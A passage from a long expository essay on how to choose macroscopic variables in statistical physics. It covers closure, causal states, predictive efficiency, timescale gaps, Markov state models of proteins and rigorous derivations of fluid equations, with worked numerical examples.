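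This looks like a success for the natural summary, but a count of the left-hand molecules among only the first ten is closed as well, and so is a count among any other subset. Forty molecules have about a trillion subsets, each with its own closed count. Closure gives no reason to prefer the count of all the molecules. What recommends it is that people usually want to know how much gas is on the left, and don't care about ten particular molecules. (The model also makes closure easy by moving molecules at random. In a real gas, the molecules near the opening have velocities, and the count leaves them out.)

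### Starting from a question

Shalizi and Moore avoid this problem by fixing the observables first. Their method comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how to find the smallest model that reproduces a process's statistics.

1. Choose some observables and record them at regular intervals.
2. For every possible history of readings, work out the probability of each possible future.
3. Put two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities for all futures. These groups are the causal states.
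4. Treat the causal state as the new macrovariable.

The causal states are always closed, even if the original observables were not. Each one contains all the information in past readings that helps predict later readings, so knowing the earlier causal states as well does not improve the prediction.

No grouping coarser than the causal states predicts as well. If a grouping of histories predicts the readings as accurately as the complete history does, it can't put together two histories that require different forecasts, because at least one of them would then get the wrong forecast. Each of its groups must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from cases with probability zero. Any other optimal summary only adds distinctions that don't affect the predictions.

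Sometimes the observables are their own causal states, as with the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium. When they are too coarse, the method splits them. For example, a piece of iron can respond differently to the same magnetic field depending on which fields it was in before. Its present magnetization can replace that history, so the field and the magnetization together are closed. Several variables may complete the set, but Shalizi and Moore show that they all lead to the same macrostates and differ only by a relabelling.

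The method can also merge macrostates. Some liquid crystals consist of rod-shaped molecules whose two ends are interchangeable. If an instrument recorded their direction as an arrow, it would record one of two opposite arrows at random, so treating the two as the same would lose no predictive power. Shalizi and Moore suggest that irrelevant variables are rare in statistical mechanics because physicists have already discarded them.

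In the four-state system, the causal states depend on which observable is recorded. If each reading is low or high, the two groups are already the causal states. Recording outer or inner instead gives a fair coin toss every time, regardless of earlier readings. All histories then give the same forecast, so there is only one causal state, and the best summary is a constant.

A third observer records only whether the system is in state 1. After one step away, the probability that the system returns at the next step is 48 per cent. After two steps away it is 46 per cent, and after a very long absence it is about 1 per cent, because the system has probably crossed to the other pair. No two lengths of absence give the same forecast, so this observer needs infinitely many causal states, one for each length, although the system itself has only four states. The dynamics and the observable together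 determine this summary completely, even though it is a very poor compression.

The mismatch arises because the moves are random, so the present state doesn't determine the past. In deterministic and reversible mechanics, each microstate has exactly one past, so a grouping of histories is also a grouping of microstates. Shalizi and Moore use this correspondence to turn causal states into sets of microstates, which some instrument could in principle measure. They admit there is no guarantee that anyone could build such an instrument.

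### How efficiently a summary predicts

A closed summary can still consist mostly of information that soon becomes useless. Shalizi and Moore measure this with predictive efficiency, the fraction of the information in a causal state that helps to predict the future. In their cubic centimetre of argon, 28.9 of the internal energy's 33.3 bits are useful over a millisecond, which gives an efficiency of 0.87. For the microstate they use a step of one nanosecond, over which about half of its $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits are useful, an efficiency of 0.5.

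Shalizi and Moore point out that the different time steps put the energy at a disadvantage in this comparison. Over a nanosecond, the energy's predictive efficiency would be almost exactly one, and over a millisecond, the microstate's would be almost zero. They propose that one closed description emerges from another if it coarse-grains the other and has a higher predictive efficiency. By this definition, thermodynamics emerges from the motion of molecules.

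The same calculation separates the closed descriptions of the four-state system. The table assumes that all four states are equally likely.

| Description | Probability of changing at each step | Bits to specify | Fraction useful for predicting the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 0.50 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Low or high | 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Odd or even | 0.49 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Outer or inner | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

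The low-or-high description is much more efficient because the system seldom crosses between the pairs. The search for a timescale gap relies on the same difference in relaxation times. Efficiency therefore gives a principled reason to prefer one closed description over another when nobody has specified which question the description should answer.

But efficiency can't replace the question of what we want to predict. Knowing whether the current state is low or high doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the next state will be odd or even. Any quantity that never changes but could have started with different values also gets the best possible efficiency score, however obscure it is. Rosas and colleagues describe a ring of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its own value to those of its two neighbours and keeps only whether the total is odd or even. Each old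 value contributes to three new cells, so whether the whole ring contains an odd or even number of 1s never changes. That single bit is closed and predicts its own future perfectly, but we learn almost nothing from it about what the cells are doing.

### Closed relative to what?

To test whether a variable's present value is enough to predict its future, Shalizi and Moore check whether adding its past improves the forecast. Rosas and colleagues use a stricter test, comparing the best forecast of a macrovariable from its own history with the best forecast from the history of the microstate. If the two are equally good, they call the macrovariable informationally closed.

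Rosas and colleagues also define a macrovariable as causally closed if its own history reveals exactly those distinctions among microscopic histories that matter for its future. Anyone who wants to control the macrovariable can then ignore the microscopic details. They compare this to a program that adds two numbers, which gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing. They prove that a macrovariable is causally closed exactly when its own history predicts its future as well as the microscopic history does, although causal closure sounds more demanding.

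The choice of test can matter a great deal. For example, a system's state could be a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and loses any whole-number part. An observer records only whether the number is in the lower or upper half. If the starting numbers are spread evenly, the readings are exactly like fair coin tosses, and past readings don't help predict the next one. The exact number, however, determines every future reading. The observer's variable therefore passes the test against its own past but fails the test against the microstate as badly as possible. An instrument that read ten binary digits instead of one would let the observer predict the next nine upper-or-lower readings.

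Under the weaker test, better instruments can reveal that a seemingly adequate summary was incomplete. This partly restores the dependence on measurement that Robertson wanted to remove. The stricter test avoids this dependence, but ordinary macrovariables don't pass it exactly. If the argon and its surroundings obey deterministic laws, someone who knew the microstate of both could eliminate the 4.4 bits of uncertainty about the energy that arise each millisecond. Small fluctuations like these are acceptable if the definition of "forced" allows a stated error. The doubling example still fails, because forecasts that would be perfect with the missing digits soon become guesses without them.

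Some groupings are closed from any starting distribution, while others are closed only from special ones. Rosas and colleagues show that closure from any starting distribution guarantees informational and causal closure, but closure only from special ones may not.

### The lattice of closed levels

A system can have many closed descriptions. Rosas and colleagues show that these form a lattice in which each description sits below its coarse-grainings, with the microstate at the bottom and the constant at the top. Any two closed descriptions have a single finest closed description above them both and a single coarsest one below them both.

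In the four-state system, the full state is at the bottom and the constant is at the top. The three groupings into pairs are between them, and none is a coarse-graining of another. An observer who wants to track both whether the state is low or high and whether it is odd or even has to track the full state.

Rosas and colleagues then simplify the lattice by comparing the causal states of each description. Pure noise has only one causal state, so they count it as equivalent to the constant, which removes outer or inner. They also treat two exact copies of the same process as a single level. The simplified lattice can be far smaller than the set of all possible groupings, which grows very quickly with the number of states and reaches 115,975 groupings for ten states.

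The simplified lattice of the four-state system still contains "low or high" and "odd or even" at the same height. It lists the closed descriptions and shows which can be derived from which, but it doesn't determine which one to use. Rosas and colleagues also warn that estimating causal states from data is difficult for large systems, so nobody could simply compute the lattice for a real gas.

### Closure in large systems

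In the lecture notes *What is Nonequilibrium?* (2025, revised January 2026), Maes is more optimistic about uniqueness. He accepts that there are many ways to coarse-grain a system, but thinks there is often a "more or less unique" physical one, which leads to a consistent thermodynamics with observable consequences. He suggests that good macrovariables obey first-order differential equations, so their present values determine how fast they change. They should also behave the same way each time they are prepared with the same values.

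He illustrates the idea with a model that the mathematician Mark Kac invented in the 1950s. Black and white balls sit at $N$ sites around a ring, with fixed markers between some of the sites. At every step each ball moves one site clockwise, and it changes colour if it passes a marker. Let $m$ be the fraction of black balls minus the fraction of white ones, and $\rho$ the fraction of gaps that contain a marker. For a very large ring, $m$ almost always follows the law

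$$m_{t+1} = (1 - 2\rho)\,m_t.$$

With markers in a tenth of the gaps, $m$ shrinks by a fifth at each step, and the ring turns an even grey.

The law can't hold for ever. On a ring with 1,000 sites and 100 markers, every ball passes every marker once in 1,000 steps. It changes colour 100 times, so it ends up its original colour. If all the balls start black, they are all black again after 1,000 steps, although the law predicts an even mix of black and white. The colour balance is closed only for typical arrangements and for times much shorter than a full turn, so whether it is closed depends on the starting distribution and the time window. The same is true of a real gas, although its return time is far too long to matter.

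If the chosen variables are closed in this way, the entropy of an isolated system can't go down, which an experimenter can check. The laws of mechanics preserve the volume of any set of microstates as it evolves, so if practically every microstate in one macrostate moves into a second macrostate, the second must be at least about as large as the first. Boltzmann defined the entropy of a macrostate as a constant times the logarithm of its volume, so the second macrostate's entropy must also be at least about as high. Maes notes that the entropy often rises and falls when the chosen variables aren't closed. A fall of more than a tiny fluctuation in an isolated system is therefore a sign that the variables are incomplete.

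*H-Theorems from Autonomous Equations* points out that a system starting in macrostate A may not reach C, even if nearly all the microstates in A move into B and nearly all those in B move into C. The microstates that arrive from A may fill only a tiny part of B, and that part could be the exception that goes elsewhere. Testing closure only on freshly prepared systems would miss this, so the test has to include systems that have been evolving for a while.

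None of this makes the physical coarse-graining unique in general. Maes says different sets of macroscopic observables can have different entropies, though he thinks few of these sets are physically useful. His argument works best where people broadly agree on what they want to predict, as they do about engines and flowing water.

### The Gibbs paradox

In an old puzzle about mixing gases, a wall divides a box into two equal halves, with gas at the same temperature and pressure on both sides. If both gases are neon, removing the wall seems to change nothing. If one is neon and the other argon, they mix, and the entropy increases by $Nk\ln 2$, where $N$ is the total number of molecules. The increase is the same however slightly the gases differ, but it is zero if they are identical.

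Suppose the left half contains neon-20 and the right half neon-22, two isotopes that differ in mass but are chemically almost identical. According to te Vrugt, the paradox shows that whether the entropy increases when they mix depends on whether we decide to count the mixing as a change in the system's state. He presents it as support for the physicist Edwin Jaynes's view that entropy is a function of the variables the experimenter has chosen.

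Both choices of variables are closed here. Someone who records only temperature, pressure and the total amount of neon can correctly predict that all three will stay constant. Someone who also records the proportion of each isotope from place to place can predict how the proportions even out. Learning about the isotopes wouldn't improve the first observer's forecasts of temperature and pressure, so leaving them out isn't a mistake by the standard of closure.

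The difference matters as soon as someone has a membrane that lets through one isotope and blocks the other. They could then, in principle, use the mixing to push a piston and extract up to $NkT\ln 2$ of work, which is about 1.7 kilojoules per mole at room temperature. This work can't be predicted from the coarser description, which has the same values before and after the gases mix. Predicting it requires a larger closed summary.

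The physical description therefore depends on which differences an observer decides to track. Critics of Jaynes's view object that entropy would then describe our knowledge rather than the gas. Te Vrugt replies that choosing the variables doesn't determine how they behave. Once someone has decided to track the two isotopes, an experiment can show whether their proportions have stopped changing, and everyone who measures them will get the same result.

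## Looking for a gap between slow and fast processes

All three ways of dividing the four-state chain into pairs satisfy closure, but a reading of the low-or-high label, {1,2} or {3,4}, stays useful far longer than a reading of either of the other two labels. When a system's processes divide clearly into slow and fast ones, we can use this difference to choose which summary to keep.

### Relaxation times and eigenvalues

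If we assign +1 to states 1 and 2 and −1 to states 3 and 4, then from any state the chain keeps its sign with probability 0.99 and reverses it with probability 0.01. The expected value is therefore 0.98 times the present value after one step and $0.98^t$ times the present value after $t$ steps. This assignment is an eigenvector of the transition matrix $P$ with eigenvalue 0.98. In general, an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $Pv = \lambda v$, which means that its expected value changes by a factor of $\lambda$ at every step.

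The relaxation time is how long the expected value takes to fall to $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of its starting value. Setting $\lambda^t = 1/e$ gives $t = -1/\ln\lambda$.

| Label | Values in states 1 to 4 | Eigenvalue | Relaxation time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Low or high | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0.98 | 49.5 |
| Odd or even | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
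| Outer or inner | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0 | 0 |

In continuous time, an eigenvector with decay rate $\gamma$ shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$, so its relaxation time is $1/\gamma$. The heavily damped spring has two rates, 0.010001 and 99.99, so its relaxation times are about 100 and 0.01.

The molecules of an isolated gas obey reversible laws, and the gas's evolution operator preserves the length of every observable, so the operator's eigenvalues describe oscillation, not decay. Physicists usually obtain relaxation times by treating the surroundings as a source of random kicks, as they do with the water around a protein. Esposito (2011), in *Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining*, points out that this method assumes a timescale gap, because the surroundings must return to equilibrium much faster than the system changes.

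### How a gap narrows the choice

Any quantity defined on the four states is a weighted sum of the four eigenvectors. If $s$ is the present low-or-high label and $r$ is the present odd-or-even label, the best forecast of a quantity $f$ after one or more steps is

$$E[f(t)] = c_0 + c_1\,(0.98)^t\,s + c_2\,(0.02)^t\,r,$$

where the constants depend on $f$. By the third step, $(0.02)^t$ is less than one in a hundred thousand. From then on, only the low-or-high label makes a noticeable difference to the forecast of any quantity at all. For example, someone might want to know whether the chain will be in state 1 ten steps from now. The probability is 45 per cent if the chain is now in state 1 or 2, and 5 per cent if it is in state 3 or 4.

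A gap between slow and fast processes is a much stronger reason to prefer a summary than closure alone, because the odd-or-even observer can predict almost nothing after a couple of steps. Over the right time window, everyone who can make a useful forecast needs the same variable.

The window also has an upper end. After 200 steps, the low-or-high label's correlation with its starting value is $0.98^{200}$, or about 0.018. A chain that started low then has only a 50.9 per cent chance of being low, so the best summary for forecasts that far ahead is a constant.

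Changing both 0.49 and 0.01 to 0.25 makes the eigenvalues 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the low-or-high and odd-or-even labels both relax in 1.4 steps. Because their eigenvalues are equal, any weighted sum of the two labels is also an eigenvector. Their sum, for example, has the values 2, 0, 0 and −2, which halve at every step as the original labels do. The dynamics therefore determine the two-dimensional space of slow variables but not which variables to use within it, and keeping the whole space means keeping the full state.

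The choice is also fragile when the eigenvalues are close. If we replace the two 0.25s with 0.26 and 0.24, the eigenvalues become 0.52 and 0.48, and which label is slower depends on which probability we raised, so a small measurement error could reverse the result. In the original chain, the same change of 0.01 would at worst give eigenvalues of 0.96 and 0.04, so the low-or-high label would still be far slower. For reversible chains, a small change in the transition matrix tilts the slow subspace by an angle of at most roughly the size of the change divided by the gap. If the gap is wide, slightly different data will therefore give nearly the same subspace.

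### Why the fast variables drop out

The low-or-high label is exactly closed for the original chain, but most systems have no short summary that is exactly closed. Now suppose the chain can cross only between states 2 and 3, with probability 0.02, and still swaps within each pair with probability 0.49. The label is no longer exactly closed, because the chain can cross at the next step from state 2 but not from state 1.

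After a few steps in the low pair, however, the chain is almost equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2, so its average chance of crossing is about 0.01. Using that average as the crossing probability gives a relaxation time of 49.5 steps, compared with 50.5 from the exact matrix. If swaps within a pair are as rare as crossings, with probability 0.02, the approximation still gives 49.5 steps, but the exact relaxation time is 85.

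Esposito gives the general argument. Let $P_k$ be the probability of macrostate $k$, let $p(j|k)$ be the probability of microstate $j$ given that macrostate, and let $W_{ij}$ be the rate of jumping from $j$ to $i$. Adding up the microscopic equations gives

$$\frac{dP_k}{dt} = \sum_{k'} V_{kk'}P_{k'}, \qquad V_{kk'} = \sum_{i \in k}\sum_{j \in k'} W_{ij}\,p(j|k').$$

This equation is exact but not closed, because the rates $V$ depend on how probability is spread inside each macrostate. If jumps within a macrostate are $\gamma$ times faster than jumps between macrostates, we can expand the solution in powers of $1/\gamma$. To lowest order, the macrostate probabilities stay constant while the probabilities inside each macrostate settle into the distribution they would reach if there were no jumps between macrostates. To the next order, the macrostate probabilities change at rates calculated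 from that settled distribution. The macrostate determines this distribution, so $V$ no longer depends on hidden detail and the equation is closed.

The argument needs the fast process to have only one settled distribution for each value of the slow variables. In *On the study of slow-fast dynamics*, Goddard, Ottobre and colleagues (2023) found that when it has several, the slow variables obey an equation with random coefficients. For example, a macrostate might contain two regions that fast jumps never connect. The region where the system starts then affects the slow variables until the system leaves that macrostate, so the investigator has left out a variable at least as slow as the ones kept.

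Esposito tested the approximation on two quantum dots, tiny traps that here hold at most one electron each. The fast dot exchanged electrons with its surroundings about seven times as quickly as the slow one, and the macrostates specified only whether the slow dot was full. Even with this modest separation, the approximation gave fairly accurate values for the entropy produced in each dot. But a voltage across the fast dot drives a current that releases heat even when the slow dot does not change. Counting only the entropy produced by jumps between macrostates misses this contribution and underestimates the total. The closed equation is therefore enough to predict whether the slow dot is full, but predicting the heat also requires the fast dot's average current.

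### Nearly decomposable systems

Economists reached a similar result by asking when they could study one industry or country without modelling the whole economy. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), Herbert Simon and Albert Ando analysed "nearly decomposable" systems, which consist of tightly connected groups with weak links between them. They showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent groups combined with a smaller system that has one variable for each group.

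*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the gap between slow and fast processes with a perfectly insulated building. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has one temperature. Between those times, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

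Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, state the theorem precisely for Markov chains. For any error one is willing to accept, there is a strength of coupling weak enough to guarantee the following:

- Up to some time $T$, each group evolves almost as if the others did not exist.
- At all times, a small matrix with one row per group predicts the total probability in each group.
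- After $T$, the totals are enough to reconstruct the probabilities inside each group.

The four-state chain goes through the same stages. If it starts in state 1, the probabilities of the four states after five steps are 0.476, 0.476, 0.024 and 0.024. The probabilities within each pair are already equal, and the two pairs then drift slowly towards 0.25 per state. In *Stochastic Data Clustering*, Meyer and Wessell (2010) use this behaviour to find unknown groups by running a chain for a while and putting items with nearly equal probabilities in the same group.

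Yu and colleagues point out that the theorem requires escape from every group to take longer than mixing inside any group, and that there is little reason to expect a large, irregular network to meet this condition everywhere. They therefore assess each group separately, by how well it retains a random walker and how thoroughly the walker mixes inside it. In a simulated power grid made of three linked copies of a smaller one, they replaced one copy with a single variable and still reproduced the behaviour of the rest well. Replacing an arbitrary connected region worked much worse. Their groups can also overlap. In a network of word associations, "nature" belonged to five groups, so a good local summary does not have to divide the states into separate macrostates.

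Simon acknowledges that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of the systems one can imagine. He thinks they are common in nature partly because complex things form much faster out of stable parts. But he also considers another explanation, that people may largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without this structure. If so, the systems that scientists understand well are a biased sample, and their success with short summaries is weaker evidence for abstractability than it seems.

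### Finding the gap in simulated molecules

Researchers who simulate proteins look for timescale gaps routinely. Their usual tool is a Markov state model, a transition matrix estimated from simulation data. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Simulate the molecule and record features such as distances between atoms.
2. Sort the recorded shapes into many small clusters.
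3. Choose a lag time $\tau$ and count how often the molecule moves from each cluster to each other cluster in that time.
4. Turn the counts into a transition matrix and calculate its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and relaxation times $t_k = -\tau/\ln\lambda_k$.

The researchers then look for a gap in the relaxation times and merge the clusters into a few macrostates. If the clusters were exactly closed, doubling the lag time would square every eigenvalue and leave the calculated relaxation times unchanged. The researchers therefore plot these times against the lag time and choose a lag at which the curves have levelled off. *Markov State Models of protein-protein encounters* (2021) gives the rule that if $n$ eigenvalues below 1 lie above the gap, the model should have $n+1$ macrostates.

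PCCA+, short for Robust Perron Cluster Cluster Analysis, is a common way to do the merging. Suppose $m$ groups of clusters were cut off from one another. The matrix would have $m$ eigenvalues equal to 1, and their eigenvectors could be constant within each group. If we plotted each cluster with its eigenvector values as coordinates, all the clusters in a group would fall on the same point. Weak links between the groups spread these points out slightly. PCCA+ maps them onto a simplex (a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three), with one corner for each macrostate.

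A cluster's position in the simplex gives its degree of membership in each macrostate, from 0 to 1. In the chain that crosses only between states 2 and 3, the four states' degrees of membership in the low macrostate are 1, 0.98, 0.02 and 0. *Computing reaction rates in bio-molecular systems using discrete macro-states* (2013) warns that the method has trouble when there is no significant gap, and that the eigenvector calculation can be unreliable when many eigenvalues are very close to 1.

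Sometimes the gap is clear. *A Two-State Model for the Dynamics of the Pyrophosphate Ion Release* simulates an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. The relaxation times levelled off at a lag of about 4 nanoseconds and showed a single gap. The researchers merged 200 clusters into two macrostates.

A clear gap does not guarantee accurate macrostates, however. *Markov State Models Reveal a Two-Step Mechanism of miRNA Loading* describes a protein model with a clear gap after the sixth slowest process. The researchers merged 480 clusters into seven macrostates, but the resulting model changed state faster than the simulation did, so they used it only for visualization. For reversible systems at equilibrium, merging states can shorten the calculated relaxation times but never lengthen them. Among groupings of a given size, the best one for slow processes therefore shortens their relaxation times least.

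In other cases, researchers have to choose the number of macrostates without a decisive gap. *Markov State Modeling of Sliding Friction* (2016) gives "5 or 6" macrostates for one of its two systems. In *Comparative Analyses of the Conformational Dynamics*, researchers tried 6 to 12 macrostates for an immune receptor and chose 12 because that model's predictions agreed well with the data. PCCA+ can also get a known answer wrong. In *Maximum Margin Clustering for State Decomposition of Metastable Systems* (2015), it split a single energy well in two in 9 of 20 trials on one test model.

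*Markov state models revisited* (Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman, 2026) explains that the lag time should be much longer than the time the molecule takes to settle within a cluster, but much shorter than the time it takes to leave. Sometimes no single lag time meets both conditions for every cluster. Even a molecule made of three amino acids has more than a hundred energy basins, so each cluster in a model of a whole protein must contain many basins.

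Aristoff and colleagues show the consequences with eight states in a row, grouped into neighbouring pairs. At each step, the system moves left or right with probability 1/3 each, so it moves within a pair no faster than between pairs. The paired model gives the correct equilibrium probabilities, but it gives an average of 36 steps to go from the first pair to the last, when the true figure is 60. Even infinite data would not correct this, because the error comes from assuming that the system settles within each pair before moving on. They avoid the bias by using separate matrices for equilibrium and for one-way travel between chosen end states. This method gives correct averages even though the groupings are still not closed.

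Experts also disagree about how much the gap should matter. In the *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, which deliberately offers no consensus, Gregory Bowman writes that a single biomolecule can have many physically sound models. To predict experiments, he prefers models with thousands or tens of thousands of small states, because instruments respond to details of a protein's structure that may have little to do with its slowest changes. He uses models with tens of states mainly for interpretation and pictures. A gap identifies the variables that matter for forecasts far enough ahead, but what an experimenter measures may depend on other variables.

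### When a gap leaves the choice open

A system whose dynamics have several gaps between slow and fast processes has several good summaries, and the time window determines which one to use. In Simon's building, someone forecasting the next few minutes needs a thermometer in every cubicle, while someone forecasting the next day needs only one per room. Chemical bonds also have distinct strengths. Breaking a typical covalent bond takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond, so ignoring everything weaker than a covalent bond leaves separate molecules. Yu and colleagues built a network of 256 nodes with groups of 16 nested inside groups of 64. As they lengthened the time window, the best grouping around a given node grew from the node alone to its group of 16, then to its group of 64, and then to the whole network.

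When several variables have the same relaxation time, even a stated window does not determine which one to choose. In the Ehrenfest model with 40 molecules and a moving probability of one half, each molecule's position, left or right, has a relaxation time of 39.5 steps. Any weighted sum of the positions has the same relaxation time, including the number of all molecules on the left and the number of the first ten on the left. The gap test therefore gives no more reason than closure did to prefer the total count.

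Counting slow eigenvectors can also overestimate how many variables a summary needs, because functions of a slow variable are slow too. Suppose the fluid around the heavily damped spring gives the weight random kicks, and choose units in which the position $x$ has a variance of 1. To a good approximation, $x$ relaxes in 100 units of time, $x^2 - 1$ in 50 and $x^3 - 3x$ in 33. Almost 10,000 functions of this kind relax more slowly than the velocity. The complete list of relaxation times therefore has no wide gap, even though those of the position and velocity differ by a factor of 10,000 and the position alone is enough for slow forecasts. An investigator can detect this by plotting each new eigenvector against the earlier ones. If the points fall on a curve, as they do for $x^2 - 1$ against $x$, the new eigenvector adds no new variable.

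Even a single wide gap does not determine exactly where one macrostate ends and the next begins. Korenblum and Shalloway, in *Macrostate Data Clustering*, consider a particle that moves between two energy wells. A sharp boundary at the top of the barrier would reintroduce fast motion, since a particle near the top can cross back and forth many times in quick succession. They instead let each microstate belong partly to each macrostate, and choose the memberships that overlap least. The slow eigenvectors do not determine that rule, so the investigator has to choose it, along with how large a ratio between successive relaxation rates counts as a gap. Both choices matter less when the gap is wide, because few microstates then have an uncertain membership.

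Many systems have only a narrow gap or none at all. Schilling (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Modelling Out of Equilibrium*, notes that physicists often justify short descriptions by a clear separation of scales, but frequently encounter systems without one. *Deep Generative Markov State Models with Experimental Restraints* (2026) adds that, without a clear gap, fixing the number of macrostates in advance can hide slow processes or split a stable state into pieces. An investigator can instead keep the memory terms or add more variables. If neither gives a short description that is accurate enough, the system may have no short closed summary over the time window being studied.

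## Fluids, integrable gases, turbulence and glasses as test cases

The timescales of slow and fast processes in air can differ by twelve orders of magnitude, while relaxation times in glass form an almost continuous range. Integrable gases and turbulent flows fall between these extremes. Integrable gases need many more variables than air does, and engineers modeling turbulence choose what to keep according to their computing power.

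### Why fluids have a few slow variables

Suppose thin layers of air are sliding past one another, with a sideways velocity that varies from layer to layer as $u(x,t) = a(t)\cos kx$. The wavenumber $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength, so long ripples have small wavenumbers. Collisions pass momentum between molecules but never create or destroy it, so the momentum of a layer can change only by flowing in or out:

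$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial j}{\partial x},$$

where $j$ is the flow of sideways momentum across the layers, divided by the air's density. When all the layers move together, nothing distinguishes one direction across them from the other, so $j$ is zero. For gentle ripples, $j$ is proportional to the slope of the velocity, $j = -\nu\,\partial u/\partial x$, where $\nu$ is the kinematic viscosity. Combining the two equations gives

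$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \nu\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}, \qquad a(t) = a(0)\,e^{-\nu k^2 t}.$$

The ripple decays at a rate proportional to the square of its wavenumber. One factor of $k$ comes from conservation and the other from the slope.

For air, $\nu$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ square metres per second, so a ripple one metre long takes about 28 minutes to relax. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, put the average time between a molecule's collisions at around a nanosecond. A quantity that collisions do not conserve, such as whether the molecules in one spot move faster north–south than east–west, relaxes within a few collisions, whatever the wavelength. Shorter ripples relax faster, and the formula gives 1.7 milliseconds for one a millimetre long and 1.7 nanoseconds for one a micrometre long,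 which is about as fast as the quantities that are not conserved. The fluid description therefore passes the test for averages over regions much larger than a micrometre and times much longer than a nanosecond, if the gas starts in an ordinary state and small errors are acceptable.

Ripples in the density of air mostly travel as sound. They oscillate at a rate proportional to $k$ and die away at a rate proportional to $k^2$, so they too are slow at long wavelengths. A snapshot of the density cannot show which way a sound wave is travelling, so density is not closed by itself. Te Vrugt and Wittkowski note that keeping only the mass density assumes that everything else relaxes on the timescale on which the density changes. For fluids, they recommend keeping the densities of mass, momentum and energy.

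For a dilute gas, the dynamics determine this list. The Boltzmann equation describes how many molecules are at each place with each velocity. Bodineau and colleagues explain that collisions conserve the total of a function of velocity, for every distribution of velocities, only if the function is a combination of 1, the three velocity components and the squared speed. These correspond to the number of molecules, their momentum and their energy, so there are five conserved densities at each place. For hard spheres near equilibrium, collisions damp the rest of the velocity distribution at no less than a fixed rate.

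Freezing adds to the list, because broken symmetry also gives a crystal slow displacements of its lattice, called Goldstone modes. A displacement of size $a$ that varies as $\cos kx$ stretches the lattice by an amount proportional to $ka$, so its energy is proportional to $k^2a^2$, and the restoring force approaches zero as the wavelength grows.

A description of ice therefore needs slow variables that a description of water does not, although both consist of the same molecules obeying the same laws. The list of slow variables depends on the temperature as well as the forces between molecules, and the temperature enters the test through the distribution of starting states.

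### How much mathematicians have proved

Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, derived fluid equations from the collisions of hard spheres. The title refers to a challenge that David Hilbert set in 1900, to get from atoms to the laws of continuous matter by rigorous mathematics. In three dimensions, their argument has the following steps:

1. Put $N$ hard spheres of diameter $\varepsilon$ in a box and choose their positions and velocities at random, almost independently of one another. (A sphere that leaves through one side of the box re-enters through the opposite side.)
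2. Let $N$ grow and $\varepsilon$ shrink while $\alpha = N\varepsilon^2$ stays fixed. The spheres fill a smaller and smaller fraction of the box, but each still collides at a steady rate. In this limit, the Boltzmann equation describes the gas.
3. Let the collision rate $\alpha$ grow. The velocities at each place then approach a bell curve, which the local density, average velocity and temperature determine completely. These variables obey the fluid equations.

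The second step was the obstacle for half a century. In 1975, Oscar Lanford proved it for a small fraction of the average time between collisions, but the third step requires many collisions per molecule. Spheres that have already collided, directly or through others, are no longer independent, and a proof has to show that the effects of this dependence stay small. Deng, Hani and Ma proved this for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a smooth solution. *On particles and waves* (2026), written to mark Deng's Fields Medal, credits the three with settling Hilbert's question for a rarefied gas of hard spheres.

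The result fits the definition of "forced" well. The quantities to predict are averages over regions of the box, the time window lasts as long as the solution stays smooth, and the error tends to zero in the limit. The fluid equations hold with probability approaching one, so exceptional starting states, such as the gas with all its velocities reversed, don't contradict the theorem.

The result concerns a limit, though, and has little bearing on a real room. The proof requires $\alpha$ to stay far below $\sqrt{\log|\log\varepsilon|}$. In a box one metre wide, a molecule's diameter is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ of the width, which puts this bound below 2, but a molecule of air collides roughly ten million times while travelling a metre.

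Dense fluids such as water are harder still. Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, compare deriving fluid equations through the Boltzmann equation with deriving them directly from the particle mechanics. On the direct route, the conservation laws follow immediately, but they form a closed set of equations only if each small region is assumed to have reached thermal equilibrium. Nobody has proved this for particles that obey Newton's laws alone, and the existing full proofs add random noise to the motion. The two routes also lead to different equations for the same variables. The Boltzmann route, which applies to dilute gases, always gives the pressure of a perfect gas, whereas the pressure of a dense fluid depends on the forces between its molecules.

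The need for a smooth solution is more than a technicality, because AI-assisted proofs in 2026 showed that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time from a smooth start. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the first such proof, which applies an outside force to the fluid. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, announced a proof without one. Real molecules cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing a real fluid before any blow-up, but the proofs do not imply that ordinary flows come close to one.

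### Doyon's theorem

Unlike Deng and his colleagues, who knew in advance which variables to look for, Doyon (2020) made no such assumption in *Hydrodynamic projections and the emergence of linearised Euler equations*. He studied infinitely long chains of quantum spins (roughly, tiny magnets) with short-range forces at nonzero temperature. He defined a projection $P$ onto all conserved quantities that are sums of local contributions or limits of such sums.

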